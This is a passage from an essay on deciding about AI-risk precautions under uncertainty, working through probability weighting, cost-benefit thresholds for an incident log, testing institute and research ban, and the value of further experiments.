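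Some arguments end in a probability, so they don't fit into a row. For these, Sempere suggests separating a model's estimate from what one believes after considering whether the model is any good. Suppose an argument implies a 40% risk, and the sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance that its concepts are sound enough to support that figure. If they aren't, she would put the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. She should use this calculation instead of a row for the same argument.

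### Deciding while still unsure whom to trust

Suppose that after all this she still can't settle on a number, and regards anything from 2% to 46% as defensible. She may not need to settle on one. A precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit is greater than its cost, so she can work out how probable the claim would have to be to justify each precaution, and then see whether her whole range lies on one side. Here are three measures with invented figures, each of which achieves nothing if the claim is false:

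| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the claim is true | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of AI incidents | £1 million | £100 million | 1% |
| Independent testing institute | £10 million | £100 million | 10% |
| Ban on one line of research | £60 million | £100 million | 60% |

The sceptic should support the log and oppose the ban at every probability in her range. Two people at opposite ends of that range could therefore agree on both policies without agreeing about whom to trust. Only her decision on whether to support the testing institute depends on which probability she accepts.

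The sceptic can use the same figures to work out how much another experiment is worth. At 10.6%, the institute's expected benefit is £10.6 million, so funding it straight away brings an expected net gain of about £0.6 million. She could first pay for another independent experiment with the same 60% and 20% chances of a positive result. The result would be positive about 24% of the time and would raise her probability to 26%. A negative result would lower it to 5.6%, and she would not fund the institute. If she funds it only after a positive result, her average gain before the experiment's cost is £3.9 million, so the experiment is worth up to about £3.3 million to her. It has no value for her decisions about the log and the ban, because neither result would change them.

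Waiting can also leave the institute able to prevent less harm. If the delay halved the harm it could prevent, the experiment would be worth less than £0.2 million. A sceptic who always asks for one more study is therefore choosing to delay, which is sometimes expensive.

She should also distrust the estimated benefits. A community that exaggerates a danger may also exaggerate how much its proposals would reduce it. If she gives only a 20% chance that the institute works as its supporters claim, and thinks that otherwise it does nothing, its expected benefit if the claim is true falls from £100 million to £20 million. The claim would then have to be more than 50% probable to justify the cost. This correction matters most when the harm is enormous. With hundreds of millions of lives at stake, a proposal could seem worthwhile at almost any probability of the claim being true, unless she also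 considers how likely the proposal is to save any of them.

Sempere has to make such choices with his own doubts unresolved. He doesn't think the gap between his own 10% and much higher estimates matters much in practice. However, it does make him somewhat more concerned about other risks, including ones nobody has thought of, and more favourable to precautions such as bunkers. A bunker might protect people in a war or a pandemic as well as in an AI disaster, so he can support building one without deciding how far to trust the arguments about AI.
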